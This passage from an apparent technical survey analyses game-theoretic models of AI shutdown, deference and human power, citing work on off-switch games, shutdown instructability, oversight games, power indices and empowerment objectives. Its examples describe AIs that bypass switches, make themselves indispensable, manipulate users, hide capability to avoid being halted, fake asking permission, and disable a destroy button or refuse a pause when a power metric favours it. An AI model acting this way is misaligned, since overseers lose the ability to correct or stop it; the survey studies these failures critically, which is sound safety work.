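If the AI always waits, the user does best by allowing the code on version 2.0 and refusing it on version 1.0, for an average payoff of 1. The pair does better if the AI runs legacy code without asking and waits only with modern code. The user then allows modern code only on version 2.0, and the average is $(3 - 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4$. No other pair of strategies does as well, so even an AI that fully shares a rational user's goals sometimes bypasses the switch.

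Suppose that, in this example, the AI cannot run code without permission, which guarantees that the user can always force "off". The best plan is then for the AI to switch itself off when it sees legacy code and to wait when it sees modern code. This yields an average payoff of $5/4$, which is one half less than without the guarantee. But if the AI can also send one bit to tell the user which type of code it has, it can always wait and leave the decision to a fully informed user. The average payoff then rises to 2, the most anyone could achieve in this game, so the guarantee no longer lowers it.

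Garber and colleagues prove a general version of the last point. If the overseer knows everything relevant that the AI knows, or the AI can communicate all it has observed, the AI can always defer without loss. If instead the AI knows everything relevant that the overseer knows, it never needs to defer.

Between these extremes, giving the user better information can make the AI defer less. In a variant of the example, the operating system is version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the code is of type A or type B. If the user sees only the first digit of the version number, the AI waits for approval with both types, and the average payoff is 1. If the user sees the whole number, the AI runs type A without asking, and the average rises to $4/3$. A user who knows the full version can allow type B everywhere except on version 1.0, where it would do serious damage. But the user also has to know that the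 code is type B, and the AI can reveal this only by waiting when the code is type B and not when it is type A.

The AI therefore communicates with its overseer by waiting. A separate message channel may not remove the need for this if it is narrow, and it can even make the AI wait less often. Garber and colleagues show that for any number of available messages, there is a game in which adding one more changes the AI from always waiting to almost never waiting.

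These results assume that the parties share a payoff, play one round, and can consult the overseer without this itself lowering the payoff. Garber and colleagues do not know how often such cases arise in practice. It is also not obvious that an AI is wrong to skip a question when this benefits everyone. Garber and colleagues reply that a payoff function may omit some of what people value, so maximizing it is not always best for them.

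### Obedience, vigilance and caution

An overseer may also have a switch that always works and no good reason to press it. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, address this case with a definition they call shutdown instructability. In their model, an AI makes a first decision, a human then either requests shutdown or does not, and the AI makes a second decision, after which it may or may not shut down. Their running example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking, which may influence whether a user asks it to stop and may open a new window if the user does. An AI's policy is shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

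- Obedience: if the human were to request shutdown, the AI would certainly shut down. In symbols, $P(S=0 \mid \text{do}(H=0)) = 1$, where $H=0$ is the request, $S=0$ is shutdown, and "do" means that we set the request ourselves instead of waiting for one.
- Vigilance: the human requests shutdown whenever, given what they know, they would expect to be worse off if the AI continued.
- Caution: if the AI shut down, the human's expected utility would be at least 0, which stands for a neutral outcome.

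Carey and Everitt prove that such a policy never leaves the human worse off than neutral on average. Whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, a vigilant human asks the AI to stop and an obedient AI does. The result is therefore at least as good as always shutting down, and caution guarantees that always shutting down is at least neutral.

Only obedience resembles a condition on ability. The overseer can force "off" only if a request leads to shutdown whatever policy the AI follows, whereas obedience requires this only for the policy the AI actually follows. An AI that could ignore requests but never would is therefore obedient. Vigilance concerns the human's behavior, including how the AI has affected it, and caution concerns the consequences of what the AI has done so far.

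Carey and Everitt added the requirement of caution because an AI can make itself indispensable. Suppose an AI takes over a city's water supply and removes the manual controls. The operators can still turn it off, but doing so would leave the city without water. Vigilant operators may therefore never press the switch, even if they would have been better off had the AI never taken over. An effectivity function can capture part of this if we split the outcome "off" into a shutdown that leaves the water running and one that does not. The operators can force only the second. Carey and Everitt similarly say that simply cutting power to an AI in an electricity network may be dangerous, and they suggest that a proper shutdown should return control to the people responsible.

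They compare this definition with two others. An AI is shutdown aligned if it shuts down whenever the human would expect to be better off that way, whether or not anyone asks. Every shutdown instructable policy is shutdown aligned, but the converse is false. For example, the chatbot might manipulate a user into giving the wrong instruction, work out what the user really wants, and then disobey the instruction, so that it still stops when it should.

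Carey and Everitt take the idea of non-obstruction from Alexander Turner. A policy is non-obstructive for a range of values the human might come to hold if, under each of them, the human does at least as well as if the AI had shut down. The chatbot fails this test because a user who came to care only about being obeyed would have an expected utility of −1, compared with 0 after a shutdown. Carey and Everitt prove that a policy is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive under every change of values and behavior that preserves vigilance. This equivalence does not include caution, so an indispensable AI can be non-obstructive.

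An overseer who can force "off" keeps that power even if they change their mind. Under non-obstruction, the human also benefits, but only while they remain vigilant.

An AI that meets all three conditions is hard to build. One older proposal, utility indifference, compensates the AI for a shutdown request so that it has nothing to gain by preventing one. But the AI then plans as if no request will come, and it may create other agents that nobody can shut down. Causal indifference avoids this by having the AI prepare for both possibilities while ignoring its own influence on which occurs, but the AI still has no particular reason to keep the human well informed. Carey and Everitt propose instead that the AI pursue its task with the three conditions as constraints. This works in principle, but to apply the constraints the AI would need to know the human's utility function, and if it knew that,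 it would need instructions much less.

### Putting shutdown ahead of the task

Nayebi gives the AI five separate utilities, so it doesn't need to know what humans value overall. In fixed order of priority, they are: waiting for the human's decision, keeping the switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task. Waiting scores 1, while acting without permission or switching itself off scores −1. The weights ensure that combined gains in truthfulness, low impact and task performance can't make up for this difference.

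In a one-round game based on one by Garber and colleagues, Nayebi proves that an AI with these utilities always waits when it can, leaves the switch working and sends only true messages. In the file example, it would wait with both types of code. If it also told the user which type it had, the pair would reach the maximum of 2. The proof does not depend on who knows what, so giving the overseer more information can no longer make the AI defer less. Nayebi also uses Carey and Everitt's theorem to show that a vigilant human benefits on average if the game satisfies caution.

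The AI in this game can still bypass the switch, so the guarantee depends on the AI having the right utilities. Nayebi allows for small errors in learning those utilities and in planning. In a single round, the chance of failure grows in proportion to these errors.

The theorem for many rounds is much weaker than it first appears. It requires each of three safety margins to exceed

$$\frac{2B_{\max}\,\gamma}{1-\gamma},$$

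where $B_{\max}$ is the sum of the four safety weights and the largest possible contribution of the task, and $\gamma$ is how much the AI values the next round relative to the present one. The margin for avoiding irreversible effects is at most the weight on that utility. Since the three weights above it are larger, $B_{\max}$ is more than four times that weight, and the requirement can hold only if $\gamma$ is below one ninth. The theorem therefore covers only AIs that care very little about the future. For these, the bound on the probability of failure contains the factor $1 + 1/\gamma + \dots + 1/\gamma^{T-1}$ for $T$ rounds, which exceeds 400 million after ten.

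Nayebi also considers attackers who might overwrite the AI's utilities, and proves that no algorithm can determine, for every modified agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. As in Dima and Ţiplea's proof, such an algorithm could also determine whether any given program halts, because we can construct an agent that does nothing until the program halts and then misbehaves. No algorithm can do this for every program. However, a randomized algorithm can check for violations within a limited number of steps in polynomial time, and the agent's owner can prove the result without revealing the agent's weights.

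An effectivity condition is useful because we do not have to predict what the agent will do. If "halt" leads to "off" whatever the agent chooses, it does so for every program the agent might run, including those that nobody can analyze. In a finite model where the overseer can see the current state, we can use the backward calculation for ATL to check this for all future rounds. As before, the model has to include everything the agent could do, so the proof no longer applies if an attacker gives the agent a new way to reach the switch.

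### Several AIs that each defer alone

Agrawal and colleagues show that AIs that would each defer to an overseer when alone may not defer when together. In their example, two countries each have an AI system that responds to cyberattacks, and both systems detect a threat to undersea cables. Each system can act, wait for approval, or switch itself off. The first number in each cell is AI 1's payoff.

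| | AI 2 acts | AI 2 waits | AI 2 off |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 1 acts | 3, 3 | 4, 2 | 4, 0 |
| AI 1 waits | 2, 4 | 6, 6 | 5, 0 |
| AI 1 off | 0, 4 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |

If AI 2 is off, AI 1 gets 5 by waiting and 4 by acting, so it defers. If both are running and both wait, neither gains by changing its choice. The same is true if both act, because an AI that waits while the other acts gets 2 instead of 3. AI 1 should wait if it thinks AI 2 has more than a one-in-three chance of waiting and will otherwise act. Each AI may therefore bypass its overseer because it expects the other to do so.

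This can happen even when all parties share the same payoff. Agrawal and colleagues prove that deference survives if the two plans' values simply add, because the other AI's choice then adds the same amount to each of an AI's options. A small departure from additivity can end deference. With $\sigma = 1$ and $\beta = 1$, an AI alone defers if it expects its plan to be worth between −0.5 and 0.5. Suppose it expects 0.4, but carrying out both plans yields 0.15 more than the sum of their separate values. If the other AI acts, the plan's expected contribution is 0.55, which is above 0.5, so this AI acts too.

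*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) describes an earlier model in which two AIs can either choose an action or ask a human to choose for them. When the AIs are unsure whether their interests conflict, in some cases one becomes more willing to ask as the human becomes less rational. A designer who has tested each AI separately could not easily predict this.

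Guarantees combine more reliably than incentives. If each country's overseers can force their own AI off, and neither off switch interferes with the other, superadditivity implies that together they can force both off, whatever the AIs expect of each other. The overseers may still not use the switches. If the payoffs in the table are also those of the two governments, each may approve immediate action for the same reason that its AI would have taken it.

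### Correction that needs the AI's consent

Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, study an AI that works over many steps. At each step, the AI proposes an action and chooses whether to "play" (go ahead alone) or ask. At the same time, the human chooses whether to trust the AI or oversee it.

| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| AI plays | proposed action | proposed action |
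| AI asks | proposed action | human may substitute another action or shut the AI down |

Either party can guarantee that the proposed action goes ahead, but correcting it requires both. Overman and Bayati chose this design to model settings where forced intervention is impractical or impossible and safety depends on the AI's willingness to ask its overseer.

Their main theorem gives conditions under which this willingness is enough. There must be a single function that changes by the same amount as a player's payoff whenever that player changes strategy, and the human must get no separate benefit from being asked. Then, if the AI gains by playing instead of asking at some state, the human does not lose. Giving both players the same payoff is the simplest way to meet these conditions, but it makes the theorem unsurprising, since whatever benefits one player benefits the other. Overman and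 Bayati also cover players whose rewards include private parts of size at most $\kappa$ per step. The human's loss is then at most $4\kappa/(1-\gamma)$, or $400\kappa$ if $\gamma = 0.99$, so even slightly different goals allow a considerable loss over a long task.

In a simulation, a trained agent's usual route to a goal crossed lava in three places, and the overseer could only pick a random safe move. The agent learned when to ask, and the overseer learned when to oversee. The rate of unsafe moves fell from about 15 percent to zero, with the agent asking and the overseer overseeing in about 28 percent of cases each. In a second experiment on 144 tasks with simulated software tools, two language models of about 30 billion parameters learned the two roles. They also learned to coordinate on risky steps, though a model playing the human is weak evidence about real overseers. In both experiments,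 the shared payoff penalized unsafe actions. With a different payoff, an AI could act without asking at every step, and the human would have no move to stop it.

### The power to halt as leverage

A party can benefit from a power without using it, because the other party takes that power into account. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models humans and AI as two parties who divide a fixed stock of resources. What each can secure depends on its disagreement point, which is what it would get if they failed to agree. An AI that does not care about humans will leave them resources only if it needs what they supply or they can make it worse off.

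Suppose an AI no longer needs humans and would produce an amount $\kappa$ of whatever it values if it took everything. If the two sides fail to agree, humans can destroy a fraction $\gamma$ (not the discount factor of the earlier models) of this output, leaving $\kappa(1-\gamma)$. Giving humans a share $x$ leaves the AI with $\kappa(1-x)$, so the AI prefers an agreement to a conflict exactly when $x < \gamma$. For example, if humans need a tenth of the resources to be as well off as they were before AI, and they can destroy a fifth of the AI's output, then an agreement can give them enough without their ever carrying out the threat. Whether they get such an agreement also depends on the two sides' bargaining power.

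Mohseni assumes that $\gamma$ shrinks as AI becomes more capable. If the damage humans can do stays the same while the AI's output grows fivefold, $\gamma$ falls from a fifth to a twenty-fifth, and the AI would rather accept the damage than give humans the tenth they need. A reliable off switch, by contrast, would stop all of the AI's output, however large, so $\gamma$ would stay at 1 as long as the overseers could force "off" and would be willing to.

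The power to halt can also lead to outcomes that both sides would rather avoid. In another part of the model, humans can halt the transition to a more capable and independent AI. A stronger AI may not keep promises it made while weak, so humans halt the transition if they expect a worse bargain later, even when some later bargain would have benefited everyone. A binding commitment would solve this, but the parties have to make it while humans still have leverage.

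Humans also have to know when to halt an AI. Mohseni shows that all highly capable AIs hide their capability if humans would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, such AIs are not too common, and the AIs lose little enough by hiding it. Even well-aligned ones hide it, since they too do better if they are not halted. Humans then learn nothing about capability from evaluations, so they can still halt an AI but don't know when they would want to.

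Mohseni's last result on control concerns humans who value being able to correct the AI. When the AI has nearly all the bargaining power, they end up better off than before AI only if the AI gives their welfare a weight of at least

$$\frac{\rho g}{\rho g + c},$$

where $c$ is the weight humans place on control, $g$ is the value of the AI's goal at the agreed division, and $\rho$ is the probability that humans correct the AI if they have full control. With $g = 1$ and $c = 0.5$, the required weight is one half if $\rho = 0.5$ and two thirds if $\rho = 1$. The more often humans would use their control, the more the AI has to care about them before it agrees to let them have it. This result treats control as part of the bargain. Overseers who can force "off" against everything the AI can do already have that much control, and do not need the AI to agree to it.

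## Numerical measures of power and their simulations

An effectivity function records only whether an agent or group can guarantee an outcome. It doesn't distinguish an overseer whose halt signal gets through 99 times in 100 from one whose signal never gets through, because neither can force a shutdown. That difference matters to anyone who runs the system. Numerical measures can express it, but each requires assumptions that the lists of guarantees did not need.

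### Counting the coalitions that need a member

A power index assigns each player in a yes-or-no game a number that measures their influence. Voting theorists needed such indices because, as *An Axiomatization of the Shapley-Shubik Index for Interval Decisions* (2019) notes, the weights in a weighted vote do not always reflect influence. If three parties hold 49, 49 and 2 seats and a motion needs 51, any two parties can pass it but none can pass it alone, so the party with 2 seats has as much influence as each of the others.

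The Banzhaf index looks at every coalition that a player could join and counts the swings, which are the cases where joining gives the coalition a power it lacked. With $n$ players, the score of player $i$ for forcing $X$ is

$$\frac{\text{number of coalitions } C \text{ without } i \text{ such that } X \notin E(C) \text{ and } X \in E(C \cup \{i\})}{2^{n-1}}.$$

In the co-signature design, overseer 1 can help the AI disable overseer 2's halt button. The design has three players, so each could join four coalitions.

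| Player | Swings for forcing $\{d\}$ | Score | Swings for forcing $\{o\}$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | overseer 1; both overseers | 2/4 | overseer 2 | 1/4 |
| Overseer 1 | AI; AI and overseer 2 | 2/4 | nobody; AI; overseer 2 | 3/4 |
| Overseer 2 | none | 0 | AI | 1/4 |

The empty coalition ("nobody") is a swing for overseer 1 because overseer 1 can halt the system alone. The AI's only swing for shutdown is the coalition of overseer 2 alone, whose button works only if the AI cooperates. With an ordinary switch that either overseer can press, the AI scores 0 for shutdown and the overseers score 2/4 each. A player that scores 0 is a dummy for the statement, so the index includes the earlier dummy test for corrigibility and also measures how far a design falls short of it.

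The scores depend on the statement because each statement has its own set of coalitions that can force it. Overseer 1 and the AI have equal influence over whether the plan is certain to go ahead, and overseer 2 has none. Over shutdown, overseer 2 has some influence, and overseer 1 and the AI are far apart. Averaging the two scores gives 5/8 for overseer 1, 3/8 for the AI and 1/8 for overseer 2, but weighting them equally is a judgment about which outcomes matter. *Effectivity and Power* (Karos and Peters, 2018) derives from axioms a class of power indices for effectivity functions. Unlike indices for a single yes-or-no game, these can take the issues at stake into account. The paper uses the United States legislative system as an example.

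The Shapley–Shubik index assumes that players join a coalition one at a time in random order, and measures how often each player's arrival makes the coalition able to force the result. For shutdown in the co-signature design, overseer 1 gets 4/6 and the others get 1/6 each. Shapley–Shubik scores always add up to 1, whereas the Banzhaf scores for shutdown add up to 5/4. Both indices give a dummy a score of 0. *The inverse problem for power distributions in committees* (Kurz, 2014) lists which of these properties each common index has.

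Neither index can replace the list of guarantees, because a player who can act alone may have as many swings as a player the others need. For shutdown, the Banzhaf index is 2/4 for each overseer and 0 for the AI, both when either overseer can press the switch and when the switch needs both overseers' keys. Yet one overseer can stop the AI alone only in the first design.

The Banzhaf index also treats all coalitions as equally likely, although an AI and the overseer it reports to may be far more likely to act together than two overseers who never meet. In *Power Measurement as Sensitivity Analysis*, Napel and Widgrén (2004) define a player's power in a given situation more broadly, as how much the outcome would change if that player's behavior changed. Power in advance is the average of this over the preferences, actions and procedures one expects. The established indices are special cases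 of this definition. The broader measure is more realistic, but it depends on predictions about behavior.

### Forcing an outcome with a given probability

If players may randomize, a coalition $C$ can force a statement $\varphi$ with probability at least $p$ when

$$\text{there is a } \sigma_C \text{ such that, for every } \sigma_{N\setminus C},\quad \Pr(\varphi) \ge p,$$

where $\sigma_C$ and $\sigma_{N\setminus C}$ are strategies that may use chance. In Matching Pennies, a fair coin toss guarantees a player a match with probability one half, and no other mix guarantees more, because the opponent may show the side that the player shows less often. Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistic Model Checking for Strategic Equilibria-based Decision Making*, solve the same game with payoffs of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, which gives an average payoff of 0.

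By the minimax theorem, the highest probability that a coalition can guarantee for $\varphi$ and the highest probability that everyone else can jointly guarantee for $\neg\varphi$ add up to 1, so knowing one gives the other.

A numerical measure helps with the jammed radio, where the overseer sends a stop signal on one channel while the AI jams one. With two channels, an overseer who picks at random can force a shutdown with probability one half. With ten channels, of which the AI can still jam only one, the probability is nine tenths. The yes-or-no classification treats both parties as fully unable in either case. The nine tenths figure assumes that the AI cannot predict which channel the overseer will pick, so a poor random number generator would undermine it.

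Guarantees of this kind weaken when coalitions combine them. If one coalition can force $\varphi$ with probability $p$ and a separate one can force $\psi$ with probability $q$, together they can guarantee both only with probability $p + q - 1$, because the two may fail on different occasions. If ten separate safeguards each work with probability 0.99, the guaranteed probability that all ten work is only 0.9.

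For decisions over many steps, Kwiatkowska and colleagues use concurrent stochastic games. As in the game models for ATL, the players choose at the same time in every state, but their joint action determines only a probability for each possible next state. A version of ATL with probabilities can then express the guarantee. Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-player Equilibria Verification for Concurrent Stochastic Games*, give the example of three robots, where the formula

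$$\langle\!\langle \text{robot}_1 \rangle\!\rangle\, P_{\ge p}\,[F\, \text{goal}_1]$$

means that robot 1 has a strategy that gets it to its goal with probability at least $p$, whatever robots 2 and 3 do.

In the earlier example, the AI must pass through a warning state before it can disconnect its switch. If the halt command fails one time in ten, independently each time, an overseer who allows work and halts at the warning prevents disconnection with probability 0.9, whatever the AI does. A second warning state raises this to 0.99 and a third to 0.999. Ordinary ATL would have to treat each failed halt as a possible move by an opponent, so all three designs would count as failures.

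The program PRISM-games checks such formulas. For a fixed number of steps, it works backward from the last step. For unlimited time, it repeats the calculation until the values settle, which gives an approximation. On each pass, it solves a small game like Matching Pennies at every state. It can also output the strategy that achieves the probability.

In one case study, three users send packets over a shared channel, and packets sent at the same time interfere with one another. The program calculates the highest probability of delivery before a deadline that user 1 can guarantee if the other two work together against it. User 1's best strategy is to choose at random whether to send at first, and then to send for certain once the others have finished or the deadline is close.

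PRISM-games can also look for equilibria among coalitions with different aims, and the 2020 paper extends this to more than two coalitions. A probability obtained in an equilibrium is weaker than a guarantee, because it depends on the other coalitions following their equilibrium strategies.

### Empowerment as channel capacity

The next measures describe how much a person can do overall instead of how surely they can bring about one result. In 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv defined an agent's empowerment as the capacity of the channel from its actions to the states that follow. Imagine that the agent uses its actions to send a message to someone who sees only the resulting state. Empowerment is the largest amount of information, in bits, that one action can carry:

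$$\mathfrak{E} = \max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{I}_\pi(a; s'),$$

where $\pi$ gives the probability of each action $a$, $s'$ is the next state, and $\mathbb{I}$ is the information that one provides about the other. An agent that can bring about any of $k$ different states for certain has an empowerment of $\log_2 k$ bits.

With the working off switch, an overseer whose AI always acts on its plan can produce $d$ or $o$, so the overseer's empowerment is one bit. If the AI instead tosses a coin between acting and revising, allowing it to proceed leads to $d$ or $r$ at random, while halting it still leads to $o$. Empowerment is still one bit, because the outcome always shows whether the overseer halted the AI. But an overseer who wants the original plan now gets it half the time instead of every time.

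*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) measures a person's power by the goals the person could attain. It proposes that an AI should make increasing this power its own objective, without trying to learn anyone's actual goals. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) rebuilds the measure on more explicit axioms.

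### From attainable goals to bits

In the 2026 version, a goal $g$ is a set of states in which the person would count it as attained. The person's capability $C^g(s)$ is the probability of reaching the goal from state $s$, reduced by a discount factor for each step of delay. Calculating it requires a model of what the person would do if they had that goal, together with the expected behavior of the AI and of everyone else. The person's power at $s$ is

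$$I(s) = \log_2 \sum_{g} C^g(s)^{\zeta}, \qquad \zeta > 1.$$

Someone who can choose freely among $k$ goals has $\log_2 k$ bits, as with empowerment.

Axioms for capability determine only the general shape of $C^g$. Heitzig and Potham choose the discounted probability because it is the simplest formula that fits, and they call this a pragmatic choice. The formula for $I$ follows more tightly from their seven axioms:

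- Only the number of goals at each level of capability matters, not which goals they are.
- Power rises continuously with the capability for each goal.
- A comparison of two situations does not depend on the level of a goal that is equally attainable in both.
- Adding an unattainable goal changes nothing.
- Shifting capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power.
- Reducing all capabilities by the same factor does not change which of two situations gives more power.
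- If two situations do not interact and a goal is a pair of goals, one from each, the person's total power is the sum of the two amounts.

The first four axioms imply that power is an increasing function of a sum $\sum_g f(C^g)$. The fifth makes $f$ strictly convex, so being certain to reach one goal counts for more than having a 50% chance at each of two. The sixth leaves only $f(x) = x^\zeta$ with $\zeta > 1$, up to a constant factor. The seventh gives the logarithm. When two situations do not interact, the capability for a pair of goals is the product of the separate capabilities, so the sum over pairs is the product of the two sums, and the logarithm turns this product into a sum.

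The axioms do not determine $\zeta$. Heitzig and Potham recommend 2, partly for symmetry. With $k$ possible outcomes, a person who can choose among them has $\log_2 k$ bits, and a person who faces one fixed outcome has 0. If chance picks each outcome with equal probability whatever the person does, the formula gives $(1-\zeta)\log_2 k$. With $\zeta = 2$ this is $-\log_2 k$, so complete control by chance is as far below zero as complete control by the person is above it.

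### The off switch in bits

To calculate the overseer's power in the working-switch example, we take $\{d\}$, $\{r\}$ and $\{o\}$ as the possible goals, set $\zeta = 2$, ignore delay, and assume that the overseer knows how the AI behaves and makes no mistakes. If the AI asks first, the overseer can state a preference for the plan or the revision.

| Expected behavior of the AI | Capability for $d$ | for $r$ | for $o$ | Sum of squares | Overseer's power |
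|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always acts | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 bit |
| Acts or revises with equal probability | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.585 bits |
| Asks, then obeys | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1.585 bits |

Unlike empowerment, this measure reflects the harm done by the coin toss. The exponent causes all of the loss, since with $\zeta = 1$ the first two rows would both give one bit. If the overseer picks the wrong option one time in ten, the AI that asks leaves $\log_2(3 \times 0.81)$, or 1.28 bits.

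Every coalition has the same guarantees in all three rows. The measure changes because it depends on what the AI will probably do, which the list of guarantees ignores. It is therefore sensitive to faults that the lists missed. If the AI pretends to ask and then carries out its plan anyway, the overseer's power drops from 1.585 bits to 1. If someone has crossed the wires, so that asking for the plan produces the revision and vice versa, an overseer who knows about it still has 1.585 bits. An overseer who doesn't know gets the wrong result for both goals and can rely only on the halt button, which leaves 0 bits.

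The measure's dependence on predictions is also a weakness. Suppose the AI can disable the switch but always asks and obeys. The overseer's power is then 1.585 bits, although $\{o\}$ is missing from the overseer's list. If there is a one percent chance that the AI will instead disable the switch and carry out its plan, the capabilities for $r$ and $o$ fall to 0.99 and the overseer's power falls to 1.566 bits. This drop of about 0.02 bits is very small for a one percent chance of losing control altogether. The measure gives shutdown no more weight than any other goal, so anyone concerned with shutdown has to check the capability for $\{o\}$ separately.

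### Several people, and an AI that acts on the measure

An objective for an AI must also settle whose power counts. Heitzig and Potham combine the power $I_h$ of every human $h$ into

$$P = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h},$$

where a larger $\xi$ protects the least powerful more strongly. With $\xi = 1$, two people with one bit each give $P = 0$. Take the bit from one of them and raise the other to ten bits, and $P$ falls slightly below 0. No increase for the second person could make up for the first person's last choice between two options. Heitzig and Potham concede that this may look extreme, and defend it by appeal to the idea of minimal individual rights.

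Two further steps combine these values over time and over uncertain futures. The AI then picks higher-valued actions more often but doesn't always pick the best one. Heitzig and Potham want this restraint because the measure will almost certainly miss some aspects of power, and an AI that maximized the measure might drive those aspects to very bad levels.

Such an AI would limit the choices it offers, because people make more mistakes with long menus. It would also ask for confirmation. Suppose a person gives the wrong answer one time in ten and values a result one percent less for each step of delay. Without confirmation, the person's capability for either of two requests is 0.891. One confirmation raises it to 0.964 and a second lowers it to 0.958, so the AI asks once. In the 2025 version, which discounted delays slightly differently, the AI asks twice.

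### Why the AI would make commitments

People can use an AI better if they know how it will respond. The 2025 version accounts for this by assuming that a person expects the worst action the AI has not ruled out. Heitzig and Potham say they chose this assumption for the incentive it creates, not for its realism.

In the paper's example, a person wants either task A or task B, and the AI does not know which. The person can press one of two buttons. If the AI openly commits to doing A after one button and B after the other, a rational person can get either task, which is one bit of power. If the AI just does one of the tasks, the person has 0 bits. If the AI keeps its plan for the buttons secret, the person has no reason to prefer either and presses one at random. Each goal then has a capability of one half, and the person's power is $\log_2(2 \times 1/4)$, or −1 bit. An AI that maximizes the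 person's power therefore labels the buttons to show which task each one triggers.

The 2026 paper proves a more general result for one perfectly rational person who gives some probability to every action the AI has not ruled out. If the AI can bind itself to any deterministic plan, and the person's goals do not concern the commitment itself, the AI does at least as well by announcing and committing to its best plan at the start. An AI that maximized the person's empowerment would have no reason to do this, because channel capacity does not depend on what the person believes.

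A binding commitment not to disable the switch also restores $\{o\}$ to the overseer's list, while a nonbinding intention not to disable it raises only the overseer's expected power.

### The gridworld experiment

Heitzig and Potham tested the 2025 version in a gridworld, a small map of square cells. A simulated human wanted to reach a particular cell but could not open a locked door in the way. A robot could fetch a key and unlock the door. The robot did not know the human's goal, and the researchers counted every open cell as a possible goal.

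Training had two phases. First, the program learned how the human would behave for each possible goal, with extra rewards for getting closer to the goal to speed up learning. Then the robot learned its own behavior by trial and error, with a reward based only on the human's power. Both phases stored their estimates in tables rather than neural networks. The exponent was 2, and both the human and the robot discounted the future by one percent per step.

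The researchers ran the training five times with different random seeds. In all five runs, the robot picked up the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the human's way. The last step is the most informative, because a robot standing in the doorway would have kept the human from reaching any cell beyond it.

The experiment shows that the objective can produce useful help without any knowledge of the human's goal. It is weak evidence about safety because there was only one human, whose behavior the program had itself learned, and the robot had no off switch to protect or disable. More open cells also meant more power by definition, so opening the door was bound to be worthwhile if learning succeeded. The 2026 paper is theoretical and leaves large-scale estimation and empirical tests to a companion paper.

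### Which goals count, and who models the world

The number of bits depends on how finely one divides the goals. Suppose the AI's work can be printed in four typefaces, and each counts as a separate goal. An AI that always acts on its own plan but lets the overseer choose the typeface leaves the overseer five attainable goals, counting shutdown, or 2.32 bits. An AI that asks which plan to follow but always uses the same typeface leaves three, or 1.585 bits. The first AI scores higher, though few overseers would prefer it. An effectivity function avoids this problem because dividing outcomes more finely does not change who can force a given statement, such as "off", to be true.

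Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a badly chosen set of goals can distort the measure and invite manipulation. In 2026 they consider, as one remedy, making every possible state a goal, which simplifies the calculation and means that nobody has to choose the goals separately. But this moves the typeface problem into the world model, where someone still has to decide how much detail a state contains. In 2025 they had considered single states too specific as goals for complex environments, partly because the resulting measure would behave badly when someone refined the model.

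The AI also needs a model of how people behave, and it has an incentive to overestimate how well they use their options, because it can then score highly while leaving them with little real power. Heitzig and Potham call this danger "wishful thinking" and want independent experts to attack the whole approach, including the training of the world model, its level of detail and the choice of goals. Even with an accurate model, the AI might give people false beliefs about one another if this improved their chances of reaching their goals. Heitzig and Potham suggest a penalty for such false beliefs, which would address only one form of manipulation.

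### An AI that refuses a pause

The 2026 paper presents corrigibility as emerging from the objective, without having to be imposed separately. Its analysis of a pause button and a destroy button, each of which the AI can enable or disable, shows the limits of this claim. Being able to press a button gives the human some power, but the human loses the AI's help while it is paused, and permanently if it is destroyed.

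For most parameter values, the AI disables the destroy button and leaves the pause button working. Suppose the human's baseline power is 100 with the AI's help and 90 without it, and the AI values each future step one percent less than the one before. Unless destruction is very unlikely, the AI leaves the pause button working only if it expects the human to press it in fewer than about one step in eleven. This limit is lower when the human depends more on the AI. By the same formula, it is about one step in a hundred if the human's power would fall to 50 without the AI.

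Heitzig and Potham reply that the AI refuses only when refusing increases measured human power, so it is unclear whether anyone should object. This reply is least convincing when a pause matters most, because people want to stop an AI when they suspect that its model or objective is wrong, and the AI would use that same model and objective to decide whether to let them.

The paper's appendix contains a more promising idea. The AI could assume a small probability that it will break down, and another that it will become corrupted and start to reduce human power. Assuming it might break down should make it less willing to let people depend on it, and assuming it might become corrupted should give it a reason to value a working pause button. The strength of that reason would still depend on the probabilities it assumes.

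If designers put the pause button out of the AI's reach, the measure could still guide how the AI uses its remaining discretion. Heitzig and Potham also mention using human power as a constraint, so that the AI assists a particular person but may not take actions expected to reduce the long-term power of people in general.

### Control without any power to intervene

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) gives "control" another numerical meaning. In a delegation game, several people each hand all decisions to an AI agent, and the agents then deal with one another. Each agent gets two scores for control, alignment and capability, both between 0 and 1. Alignment measures how closely the agent's preferences match those of the person it represents, from 0 for opposite preferences to 1 for identical ones. Capability is the fraction of the possible gain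 that the agent achieves, given the other agents' behavior. For example, an agent that could have ended up anywhere between 2 and 10 and gets 8 has a capability of 0.75.

Two more scores describe cooperation. One measures how similar the agents' preferences are, and the other measures how well the agents avoid the losses that come from each pursuing its own aims. Sourbut and colleagues use these scores to bound how far the people's average welfare can fall below its maximum. They also prove that in some games with perfect control, where every agent is fully aligned and fully capable, the only equilibrium has nearly the worst possible welfare.

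Simulations tested the theory on random games with about ten outcomes, varying one score at a time while holding the others at 0.9. Welfare rose as each score increased, and alignment mattered more than capability. Alignment was also easier to estimate from limited observations, because judging capability requires knowing what the agents could have achieved by acting differently.

In Sourbut and colleagues' model, an agent with perfect control scores acts exactly as its principal would wish. But the principals take no actions, so they cannot force any result that was not already certain. If the agents follow a fixed plan that leads to one outcome, Heitzig and Potham's measure gives each principal 0 bits, even if that outcome is everyone's favorite. Sourbut and colleagues leave to future work games in which the principals can also act.

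## Tests of running AI systems and of the people who oversee them

The theorems and game models all start from a completed table of outcomes, with one cell for each pairing of an AI action and an overseer action. Nobody has such a table for a running AI system. Each test run fills in one cell, and the tester has to infer from a few cells what either party could force.

### What a single run can establish

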